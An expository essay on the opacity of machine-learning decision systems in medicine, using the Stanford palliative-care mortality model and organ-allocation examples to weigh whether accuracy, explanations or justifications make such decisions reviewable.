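# Opacity of machine decisions in moral contexts and whether explanations can make them reviewable

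## What makes an automated decision opaque, and what makes it a moral one

Hospitals, lenders and public agencies use software to make decisions about individual people, or to advise the staff who make them. The software may set a credit limit, sort housing applications or pick out the patients a specialist should see first. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which engineers run a program that derives rules from past cases instead of writing the rules themselves. The results can be accurate even when nobody, including the engineers, can say why a particular person got a particular answer. This is usually called opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose way of getting from one to the other nobody can understand.

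Opacity is most troubling when a decision is morally loaded, meaning that whether it is right depends on values as well as facts. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what is missing when such a decision comes without reasons people can understand. They also disagree about whether an explanation of what led the system to its output would help anyone find out that the decision was wrong. Many of their examples come from medicine, such as a system that predicts which hospital patients will die within a year.

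### From a patient's record to a decision

In *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017) describe a system they built at Stanford. It searches hospital admissions for patients likely to die in the next 3 to 12 months, so that a palliative care team (specialists in comfort and planning care near the end of life) can reach them in time. Doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and fewer than half of the inpatients who need palliative care receive it.

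An automated decision starts from a set of features, each of which is one piece of information about a case. Avati and colleagues divided the past year of a patient's record into four periods and counted how often each diagnosis, procedure and prescription code occurred in each. Adding age, gender, race and some summary counts brought the total to 13,654 features, most of them zero for any given person.

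A model is a formula that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number in that range. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the End-of-Life Index supplied with Epic's patient-record software works this way, with 46 features. Stanford's 2017 model was a deep neural network, which repeats the weighting in layers. Each of the 512 units in the first layer takes its own weighted sum of all the features and passes it through a simple curve. The 512 results feed another 512 units, and so on through 18 layers until the network produces a single number. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 11.5 million weights.

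Training sets those weights, without anyone choosing them. The program runs the records of 128 past patients through the network, measures how far the scores were from what happened to those patients, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Avati and colleagues trained their network on the records of about 177,000 people. The finished network gave a score of 0.946 to one 81-year-old with a history of bladder and prostate cancer.

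A score leads to a decision only once somebody sets a threshold above which a patient's name goes to the palliative care team. Avati and colleagues reported that 90 percent of the patients above a strict threshold died within the year, but these deaths were only 34 percent of all deaths. The test group held 22,134 patients, of whom 1,606 died, so the strict threshold would identify roughly 546 of the dying, include about 61 people who lived, and miss about 1,060 who died. A lower threshold would find more of those 1,060 but would also send the team to more people who were not dying, and no fact about mortality determines which threshold is better.

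Let M be the harm of missing a dying patient and F the harm of flagging someone needlessly, measured in the same unit. If a patient has probability p of dying, leaving them alone has an expected harm of p × M, and flagging them has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Flagging does less harm when p is greater than F / (F + M). So anyone who sets a threshold for flagging also decides, knowingly or not, how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

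According to Lu and colleagues, Epic suggests a threshold of 0.15 for hospitals that want to miss few patients and 0.45 for those that want few needless flags, though hospitals can choose any other. A later Stanford model, which uses a different method from the 2017 network but also predicts death within 3 to 12 months, flags patients above 0.25. By the formula, a threshold of 0.15 implies that missing a patient is nearly six times as bad as a needless flag, 0.25 that it is three times as bad, and 0.45 that it is only slightly worse. This assumes that the scores are true probabilities and that the team has time for everyone on the list, and a hospital cannot take either for granted. In Lu and colleagues' audit on general hospital wards, the later Stanford model flagged 38 percent of patients at its threshold, and Epic's index flagged 11 percent at 0.45. Other differences between the models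 also contribute to this gap. Still, whoever chose 0.45 over 0.15 helped decide how many patients would have a conversation about dying.

Value judgments shaped the Stanford network before anyone discussed a threshold, because they helped define a correct answer. Most of the training examples were patients who lived for at least 12 months after the date from which the network had to predict. For patients who died, Avati and colleagues set that date at least 3 months before death, because palliative care takes time to arrange, and at most 12 months before, partly because a limited service should focus on more immediate needs. Both reasons are sensible, but they are also judgments about whom a scarce team should help, and they influenced the weights the network learned.

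### Kinds of opacity

Opacity covers several obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses Jenna Burrell's division of opacity into secrecy, lack of skill and complexity.

The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy. A hospital may buy a risk score from a company that treats the weights as a trade secret, and then its doctors cannot follow the score even if the formula is short. Disclosure would fix that, but it would not help a doctor who has never learned to read a table of regression weights. She needs training, or a colleague who can interpret it for her. Neither disclosure nor training is enough for the Stanford network. If the hospital published all 11.5 million weights and hired statisticians to read them, they could repeat every multiplication and still be unable to explain why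 the 81-year-old scored 0.946. Avati and colleagues tried deleting one code at a time from that patient's record to see how far the score would fall. The largest drop, for the history of bladder cancer, was about 0.005, and setting the patient's age to zero lowered the score by 0.001, so no single entry accounted for the high score.

Opacity from complexity has two forms. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) adopts the distinction from Anders Søgaard. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why it gives this output for this input, as with the 0.946. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to the weights. Suppose a doctor suspects that the Stanford network gives too much importance to the number of scans in a record, and asks which past patients are responsible. That is hard to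 answer because each weight results from a great many small adjustments, and the same patients in another order could have produced different weights.

A model can have training opacity without inference opacity. A network with two weights is easy to follow in use, even though data from thousands of patients, processed in random order, shaped each weight. Size alone is enough to cause inference opacity, which Hatherley and colleagues trace to models with more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. Inference opacity hinders a doctor at the bedside, while training opacity hinders an investigator who wants to know whether bad records corrupted the model.

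All of these kinds of opacity concern the model. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adds unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record what they did. If a hospital kept no note of why it chose 0.25, nobody will recover the reason by studying the model's weights. I expect this is a common obstacle, and it is easy to remove.

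### Where the values come in

Three kinds of system get the label "moral decision", and the values sit in a different place in each.

In the Stanford case, the output is a purely factual prediction of whether the patient will die within the year. The moral choice comes afterwards, when someone decides whether to tell the patient and whether to raise the possibility of stopping aggressive treatment. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this model as an example in *Justifiability and AI*. They point out that explaining how the software arrived at a prediction would not settle whether to give the patient such a prediction.

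A false prediction can still lead to a good decision. In a check by Avati and colleagues, the palliative care team read the charts of 50 patients drawn at random from those above the strict threshold. The team judged that a referral would have been appropriate for every one of them, including any who outlived the year and so proved the prediction false. A correct prediction can also lead to a bad decision, for instance when a doctor presses it on a patient who has asked not to know.

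Other systems distribute something scarce. Organ allocation scores, for example, rank people waiting for a transplant. The ranking depends on facts about survival, but also on a view about how much survival should count against, say, time spent waiting. Babic and colleagues think the most relevant question is whether the resulting distribution is acceptable. No later event can refute a ranking the way a patient's survival refutes a prediction of death. The line between this case and the Stanford one is not sharp, because palliative care teams are short of staff and flagging patients is also a way of rationing the teams' time.

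A few systems go further and recommend what ought to be done, for example whether to continue treatment. Hildt discusses one that simulates moral decisions by linking medical facts to ethical concepts. The output of such a system includes a value judgment. A doctor who relies on a mortality score still has to decide what to do about the forecast, but if she relies on a recommendation to stop treatment, she may have left that decision to the software as well.

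### Who reviews, and what reviewing requires

Several people and institutions may be able to stop a bad decision, each with different powers. A clinician can override the system's advice. A patient can question the advice and refuse the treatment based on it. A regulator can forbid a system or restrict its use, and a court can reverse a decision already made.

People who can overrule a machine may still be unable to judge when they should. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alerts, but during the call they had no way to tell a correct alert from a false one. In a randomised trial, the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and recognised them faster, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did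 not recognise significantly more than dispatchers who worked alone. No study has established why. Hildt thinks the missing explanation may have played a part, and she also mentions poor training and a high number of false alarms.

Patients are in a worse position because they may not know that a score played any part in their care. Cobbe and colleagues object to addressing this by teaching the public how models work. They argue that it puts the burden on the wrong people, who often have no real choice about submitting to the system and who care more about its purpose and effects than its mathematics.

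All these reviewers need decisions to be reviewable, meaning that someone other than the decision's maker can check it against a standard and find that it falls short. Cobbe and colleagues developed the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, under which courts examine the decisions of public bodies. On their account, it depends on records kept at every stage, showing why an organisation commissioned the system, what data went into it, how staff tested and used it, and what happened to people afterwards. The records must suit the body that will read them, because too many irrelevant documents can hide a fault as well as a lack of documents can. The review must also be able to have consequences, such as a legal remedy or a correction to the process.

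People can review a decision without fully understanding how it came about. Babic and colleagues give the example of an appeal judge, who looks for legal errors and flaws in the stated reasons, not for what truly moved the trial judge. But the appeal judge has a trial record and stated reasons to work from, and a bare score of 0.946 comes with neither. The Stanford chart review is closer to the situation in a hospital. The team checked 50 referrals against their own clinical standard without looking inside the network. But they drew those 50 from among the patients with the highest scores, so the review could have found needless referrals but not dying patients whom the network had missed.

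Trust is a separate matter because it is an attitude of the people who rely on a system, and they can trust it for bad reasons or withhold trust for no reason. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent formula for allocating organs that weighs all the proper factors and then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand the formula, but nobody who understood it would trust it. They conclude, correctly, that understanding is not sufficient for trust. I think the example also shows that understanding helps with review, since anyone who can read the formula can find the line about the car and demand that the hospital remove it.

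## Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

A doctor who cannot follow how the Stanford network reached a score of 0.946 can still ask how often high scores have proved correct. For patients above the strict threshold, they were correct nine times out of ten, and she may feel this is reason enough to call the palliative care team. Philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether she is right. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus, and no shift towards either side over the six years they span.

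### The argument against opaque advice

The case against opaque systems usually comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician may act on advice only if she can justify acting on it.
2. She can justify acting on it only if she knows the reasons behind it.
3. An opaque system gives no reasons behind its advice.
4. So a clinician may not act on the advice of an opaque system.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is hard to deny in medicine, where a doctor must answer for what she does to a patient. Engineers who write programs to explain opaque models are in effect disputing the third. The dispute over accuracy is about the second, because a doctor who knows that a source of advice is nearly always right seems justified in following it even if she knows nothing else about it.

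Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines the two positions. According to the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she has a post hoc explanation, an account produced after the output that lets her understand why the system produced it. According to the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. The first view makes an explanation necessary and the second makes validation sufficient, so they conflict only over validated systems that come without an explanation.

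People also want reasons for different purposes. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan distinguishes three problems. The justification problem is whether anyone is entitled to believe an output without knowing what produced it. The antidiscrimination problem is how to find out whether a system treats people worse because of a trait such as race. The reconciliation problem is what to do when the system and a human expert disagree. Krishnan thinks people can often deal with these problems by other means, such as testing the system and examining the data behind it, so she doubts that interpretability matters as much as its advocates suppose.

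Her view is most convincing when the concern is discrimination. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of the patients in a group that makes up 90 percent of a hospital's intake, and about 70 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent, which doesn't show the gap between the groups. Staff can find that gap by counting errors separately for each group, without an explanation of any single output, though they may need to know more about the model to find the cause.

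Proven accuracy is harder to rely on when the doctor and the system disagree. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 percent of patients, a doctor does so for 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system will be right and the doctor wrong for 18 percent of patients, and the reverse will happen for 8 percent. The system is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69 percent. A doctor who always deferred to the system would do better than one who never did, but she would abandon a correct answer in nearly a third of the disagreements. An explanation could help her identify those cases, for instance by showing that the system had no record of a drug the patient stopped taking last week. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations do help clinicians in this way.

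### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

The best-known defence of relying on accuracy comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that health professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) sets out London's case against requiring explanations before attacking it. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, though researchers still cannot explain why it is effective. If doctors may prescribe lithium on the strength of clinical trials, he argues, the lack of an explanation cannot by itself be a reason to refuse a well-tested algorithm.

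London also thinks that a plausible explanation can do harm by making doctors confident in treatments that do not work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and retinol would help people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the other participants. In both cases doctors could offer patients an explanation, but patients needed the treatment to be tested.

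Where medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, London would put accuracy first. Suppose 10,000 patients have a certain cancer, and an opaque model detects 92 percent of cases while a model that doctors can read detects 89 percent. A hospital that insists on the readable model will miss 300 more cancers, and it should be able to name a benefit that justifies missing them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Blackman and Veerapen discuss, denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. Where she is right, the hospital does not have to choose between accuracy and readability.

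However, London's argument depends on running the right test. Researchers training models to predict deaths from pneumonia found that one model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The records were correct, but hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put such patients in danger. Checking the model against more old records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The researchers noticed it because this model consisted of rules they could read.

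London replies that such a prediction is accurate about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake is using it to decide who can go home without testing it for that purpose. He is right, and a trial in which the model made that decision would have revealed the danger, but through the deaths of people with asthma. The researchers who read the model's rules found the problem before anyone was harmed. Inspection is therefore a safer way to find some faults, even though testing may be better proof that a system works.

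### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the accuracy reply with reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, someone with good eyesight who sees a bus outside is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about retinas. Philosophers call this view externalist because what justifies a belief may lie outside what the believer could state.

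Durán and Jongsma's version, computational reliabilism, applies this to software. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is a reliable system, meaning that it gets doses right most of the time. The formal definition, which they take from earlier work by Durán and Formanek, compares two probabilities:

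P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that an unreliable process got the first results right by luck)

Suppose two programs have each produced ten correct doses. One is right 95 percent of the time. The other guesses between two doses, and would get ten in a row right about once in a thousand tries. Their records are identical, but the first has a 95 percent chance of getting the next dose right, and the second has a 50 percent chance. The definition separates reliability from luck, but it sets no minimum. A program that was right 51 percent of the time would also be more reliable than the guesser, but nobody should rely on it for chemotherapy doses. How reliable a system must be depends on how bad its errors are, which is the same sort of value judgment as choosing a threshold.

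A hospital cannot distinguish the two programs from ten correct doses, so it needs other evidence. Durán and Jongsma give four indicators of reliability. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the model's core features or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification. The third is the record of successful and unsuccessful uses of such systems, and the fourth is expert judgment. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) traces such indicators to formal methods, algorithmic metrics, expert competence and cultures of research.

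Externalism makes decisions harder to review because it allows a doctor's belief to be justified by facts she can't state, which may leave her with nothing to show a patient or a court. The indicators help only if someone has recorded the test results and the reviewer can get them.

Durán and Jongsma also make two claims about transparency that are hard to reconcile. They argue that a program that explains a black box is one more program people must take on trust, so it moves the problem without solving it. Yet they also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that if transparency is necessary, reliability cannot replace it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that their critics worried most about reliabilism as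 an alternative to transparency. Their theory is stronger if they drop the claim that transparency is necessary and count it as one more indicator of reliability, and they suggest something close to this themselves.

A more practical objection is that a system can be reliable in one place or year and unreliable in another. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges the severity of cancers. Many patients from one postcode live near a toxic factory, so the algorithm learns to favour a serious diagnosis whenever a scan from that postcode is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still favours a serious diagnosis for unclear scans from that postcode. Some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them, and nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks the same as one whose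 life the operation saved.

Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, says opacity matters for two reasons. It can stop people from making sure that a model will avoid this kind of failure outside the setting where its developers tested it, and it can prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

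The comparison with aspirin is weakest here because, as Véliz and colleagues observe, aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. They add that only randomised trials, not the indicators Durán and Jongsma propose, would reveal overtreatment like that in the factory case. That claim is too strong, since a randomised trial produces experimental data and could be part of validation. But a hospital would have to keep repeating such trials, whereas a doctor who knew that the algorithm used postcodes could have raised the alarm on the day the factory closed.

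### From a justified belief to a justified treatment

Durán and Jongsma accept that even if a system is reliable where and when a doctor uses it, and she is justified in believing its output, that belief does not yet justify any action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, at the risk of treating babies who would never have fallen ill. Others, concerned about side effects, would wait for the first symptoms, at the risk of treating an infection too late. Both groups believe the same prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe, and the data can support either choice.

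Véliz and colleagues argue that a doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis of cancer without being justified in giving the patient chemotherapy. They also doubt that belief and action can always be separated so clearly. If a black box recommends a particular course of chemotherapy, the recommendation may contain assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, which neither doctor nor patient can check. Even a diagnosis may depend on a contested idea of what counts as a healthy or normal body.

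Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the removal of both breasts first among treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor knows the side effects and knows that the system is accurate, but cannot tell her why this operation is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Holm accepts that proven accuracy may be enough in some cases. But when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, he argues, the patient needs more than a track record, and the reasoning must also include her own values as premises, which even an accurate output does not supply.

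The accuracy reply can therefore defeat premise 2 for a belief, such as the belief that this baby's risk of sepsis is high, but not by itself for an action. The doctor needs further reasons to act, though many of them don't depend on how the system works. She can explain why she would rather treat too early than too late without knowing how the algorithm estimated the risk. The need for further reasons is a serious problem mainly when the system recommends an action rather than only estimating a risk.

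### The duty to explain

Chan defends premise 2 differently, arguing that patients are owed an explanation even when the system is reliable. His Core Claim is that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation in order to treat patients effectively and to respect their dignity and autonomy. A patient who doubts an upsetting diagnosis because he lacks information may accept both the diagnosis and treatment once his doctor explains how she reached it. A patient suffering from side effects is more likely to keep taking a drug if he understands why the doctor chose it. Chan cites evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to stick to their treatment.

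Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box as a "co-pilot", as a writer uses a spellchecker, if she can confirm the suggestion from her own knowledge once she has seen it. She may also use one for patients so desperately ill that they have little to lose, provided they consent. Otherwise, Chan thinks she should not use the system. That rules out many of the cases in which a black box would be most valuable, because it would be detecting something that doctors cannot.

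Chan replies to London that lithium is a poor comparison for a black box. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but she knows why she is prescribing it. Her patient has an unstable mood, and the trials reported a certain success rate among people of similar age and sex. When a black box makes the recommendation, she does not know which facts about the patient strongly influenced it.

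Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, just as she compares him with the people in a drug trial. They add that doctors diagnose idiopathic conditions, and patients consent to treatment for them, even though these conditions have no known cause.

The idiopathic case does not quite answer Chan, because a doctor who makes such a diagnosis can usually explain how she reached it, for instance by describing the other diseases she ruled out. The reply about training data is better. If a trial found that patients did better when their doctors followed the system, a doctor has a reason to follow it for a similar patient, and she can tell him so. Lithium trials do not reveal which features of a particular person will make the drug work for him either. But if he asks why the system chose this drug for him and another for the woman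 in the next bed, the doctor can offer only the system's track record. How much that matters depends on whether he wants assurance that the advice is good or a chance to correct it.

### What doctors do with accurate advice

Accurate advice helps patients only if doctors use it well. Blackman and Veerapen collect several replies to London, including the objection that he takes for granted a link between a system's technical accuracy and patients' health. Doctors respond differently to an algorithm than to their own judgment or to a colleague. Some reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well, which is called algorithmic aversion. It is most common among people who are experts in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or find it opaque.

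A less accurate system could therefore do more good. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80 percent of cases. If they have an opaque system that is right in 90 percent of cases, but follow it only half the time, at random, they will be right in 85 percent. If they have a readable system that is right in 88 percent and follow it nine times out of ten, they will be right in about 87 percent. These figures are invented, and real doctors do not ignore advice at random, but the example shows how a preference for readable models could save lives even if the preference were a prejudice.

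Véliz and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which people overestimate a system's reliability and stop checking it. They ask whether transparency would give some protection but leave the question open. A trial could account for both kinds of mistake by measuring what happens to patients when doctors have the system, as well as how often the system is right. London asks for trials of this sort, so the objection applies more to people who rely on accuracy figures alone than to him.

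### Whether human minds are black boxes too

If premise 2 were true, it would also apply to advice from people. A consultant who glances at a patient and says something is wrong may be unable to say what she noticed. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions also lack transparency. They suspect that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on researchers who similarly conclude that people deceive themselves into thinking they understand human decision-makers, and that demanding more of algorithms that are more accurate could do harm. The magazine rightly adds that the algorithms' superior accuracy needs clear evidence in each field.

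In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues in two steps: opaque systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill disputes the second step, arguing that the unknown processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people have a good idea of what those processes might lead to. Opaque software changes quickly, and developers train it on many kinds of data for many different goals. Even if its reasons were as visible as a person's, its hidden processes would be less predictable. Hill's examples of what they might lead to range from a machine that destroys humanity to software that discriminates in new ways nobody thinks to look for.

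Human errors are easier to predict than a model's, even if Hill understates our long history of cruelty and prejudice in describing human opacity as relatively safe. A hospital knows roughly how a tired doctor goes wrong, and it can plan for that with shift limits and second opinions. It had no similar experience from which to predict that a pneumonia model would treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

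Another reason to ask more of software is that when a technical detail makes it malfunction, the people who have to fix it need to know how it works. Suppose a laboratory changes the units in which it reports kidney function, and a risk model begins to flag half the ward. Describing the model's "reasons" in the terms people use for each other, such as that it was worried about the patients' kidneys, would not help anyone find the fault. People also have a claim not to have others pry into their minds. Because software has no such claim, the limits on what a hospital may demand of a doctor do not automatically apply to a supplier.

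Some differences favour the machine. A hospital can run a model on 10,000 old cases overnight, then change one fact in each and run them again, which it could never do with a consultant. This makes it easier to hold software to a high standard of testing. On balance, a double standard looks defensible, but the reasons for it concern prediction and repair. They do not support Premise 2, the claim that nobody may ever act on advice without knowing the reasons for it. That is too strong as a general rule, because people are often right to act on the hunches of experienced colleagues.

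### When there is no outcome to check

Relying on proven accuracy assumes that somebody can check whether the advice was right, as a hospital can when a system predicts that a patient will die. Nobody can check in that way whether doctors should stop treating a patient, or whether one patient should get a liver before another. Following a system's advice on such questions is moral deference, accepting a moral verdict on someone else's word without understanding the reasons for it.

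Philosophers were arguing about whether people should defer to each other on moral questions long before machines gave moral advice. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking the question through. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. Hills defines this as the ability to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the details differ. She thinks we have strong reasons to seek this understanding, partly because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

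A doctor who stops treatment because a trusted system advised it is in Eleanor's position. She may have done the right thing, but she cannot tell the patient's daughter why. And if the next patient differs in one important way, she will not know that it matters. The second problem is more serious for patients, because she cannot recognise when the advice is wrong.

Others defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), argues that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice, and that someone who takes good advice in order to do the right thing can deserve credit for it. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if I know your moral judgment is more reliable than mine, insisting on my own exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. Exposing them to that risk for the satisfaction of understanding would be self-indulgent.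 This is London's argument applied to ethics, and it is hard to reject if I do know that your judgment is more reliable.

Deferring to a judgment without an explanation requires knowing whose judgment is more reliable. Sarah McGrath points out in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that this is hard to know in moral matters. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's prediction against the next day's weather. But to check a moral adviser, people have to compare the advice with their own moral views, which they were hoping to improve. Computational reliabilism has the same problem, because validation compares a system's results with experimental data, and no experiment shows which patient ought to get a donated liver.

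A record of accuracy for moral verdicts might measure agreement with experts. The developers of METHAD, a program that advises on cases in medical ethics, compared its advice with the judgments of ethicists. But agreement with a panel does not show that a verdict is right. If seven out of ten ethicists favour continuing treatment, the majority may still be wrong, and another panel might have split the other way.

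If a hospital instead tested the system only on cases where nearly everyone agrees, a good score wouldn't show that it could be trusted with harder ones, because systems that follow very different principles can pass the same test. Suppose one system gives each organ to the patient who would live longest with it and breaks ties by time on the waiting list, while another gives it to the patient who has waited longest and breaks ties by expected years of life. When one patient would live longer and has also waited longer, both systems choose that patient, as would most people, so both would get a perfect score on a thousand such cases. But they disagree whenever one patient would live longer and the other has waited longer. Those are the only cases where the hospital needs help, and it couldn't use the test scores to choose between the systems.

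Accuracy makes more sense where a decision should follow the patient's own wishes. If a system predicts whether an unconscious man would want a ventilator, the hospital can test it on people who can answer by comparing its predictions with what they say. But this is again a prediction about a fact, and the moral view that his wishes should decide comes from the hospital. No single person's wishes can settle who gets an organ. To choose between two organ allocation systems with perfect scores, the hospital has to decide whether years of life or time spent waiting should matter more, and it cannot begin until someone finds out which of these each system puts first.

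## Explaining a decision and justifying it

A hospital may be unable to find out whether its system puts years of life or waiting time first, but it can still look at the queue the system produced and ask whether good reasons support it. Babic and colleagues think this is the better question. In their view, the right that matters to people affected by automated decisions is a right to a justification (an account of why the decision is acceptable), not a right to an explanation of what led the system to it.

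Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved anyone.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time, because the service will test it and tell him if he is infected. He knows he could ask his doctor for a test but can't be bothered. His wish to know and his belief that donating is an easy way to find out explain why he gave blood, but they do not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him just as well without putting anyone else at risk.

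There can also be a normative reason for an action that isn't the person's own reason for doing it. Hospitals need blood, which is a normative reason to donate, but it isn't John's reason. If a nurse asks why he came in and he mentions the shortage, he gives her a good reason for donating but leaves out the fact that should make her turn him away.

### The argument for trusting an unexplained system

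Babic and colleagues start with what people expect from an explanation. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know what actually counted against him, which is the nearest thing a machine has to a motivating reason. Programs such as LIME and SHAP are meant to show him this, but they work by fitting a simpler model to the black box's output afterwards, and Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation. Two of them, Babic and Cohen, had already called such explanations "fool's gold" in *Algorithmic Explainability* (2023). The philosopher Elanor Taylor shares some of their pessimism. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), she argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

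A justification avoids this difficulty because it needs only normative reasons. These concern the patients and the values at stake, so people can supply them by moral reasoning without knowing how the system reached its decision. They can do so after the decision, since they are not claiming to report what happened inside the system.

Finally, Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a system they can't explain, provided it is reliable and justifiable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Like London, they point to a drug that nobody fully understands, in their case paracetamol. They add that people trust it mostly because of the institutions behind it, and would lose that trust if they came to believe that the drug regulator had no interest in patients' safety.

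Their main model is the appeal judge, who reviews a trial judge's stated reasons, not his motives. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she still reviews the written opinion. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands, an argument from the history of navigation is no weaker because the judge wants to protect wetlands.

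Babic and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because an appeal is a second look at a justification that already exists. This difference matters more than they acknowledge. A trial judge knows while she is deciding that she will have to defend the result in writing, and she may change her mind when she finds that she can't. When a hospital committee writes reasons for a queue that a black box has already produced, those reasons can't have influenced the queue.

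### Tom's place in the queue

In the most detailed case, Tom needs a kidney and wants to know why a system has placed him 57th in a queue of 100. To justify his place, the hospital would compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery and how long he might live afterwards. It might also hold that his race or religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

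Babic and colleagues then make the case extreme. Fifty of the patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and they fill the first 50 places. The other fifty, including Tom, are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and they fill the last 50. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, but they consider one defence, that the hospital drew the order at random and gave everyone the same chance. They think a lottery could be the right way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, though ordinarily not organs.

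A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10^29 draws, so nobody would believe a hospital that offered this defence. The hospital could more credibly say that it treats the sickest first, which would also put the white patients ahead because each of them is in worse health than every Black patient. A rule of treating white patients first would produce the same order. Tom has a much stronger complaint against that rule than against treating the sickest first, but he cannot tell from the racial split in the queue which rule the system followed.

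Less extreme queues are even harder to interpret. A fair lottery would put at least 30 white patients in the first 50 places roughly 4 percent of the time. A hospital that saw such a queue would have reason to be suspicious, but it could not tell from the queue alone whether the cause was chance, a medical difference or prejudice.

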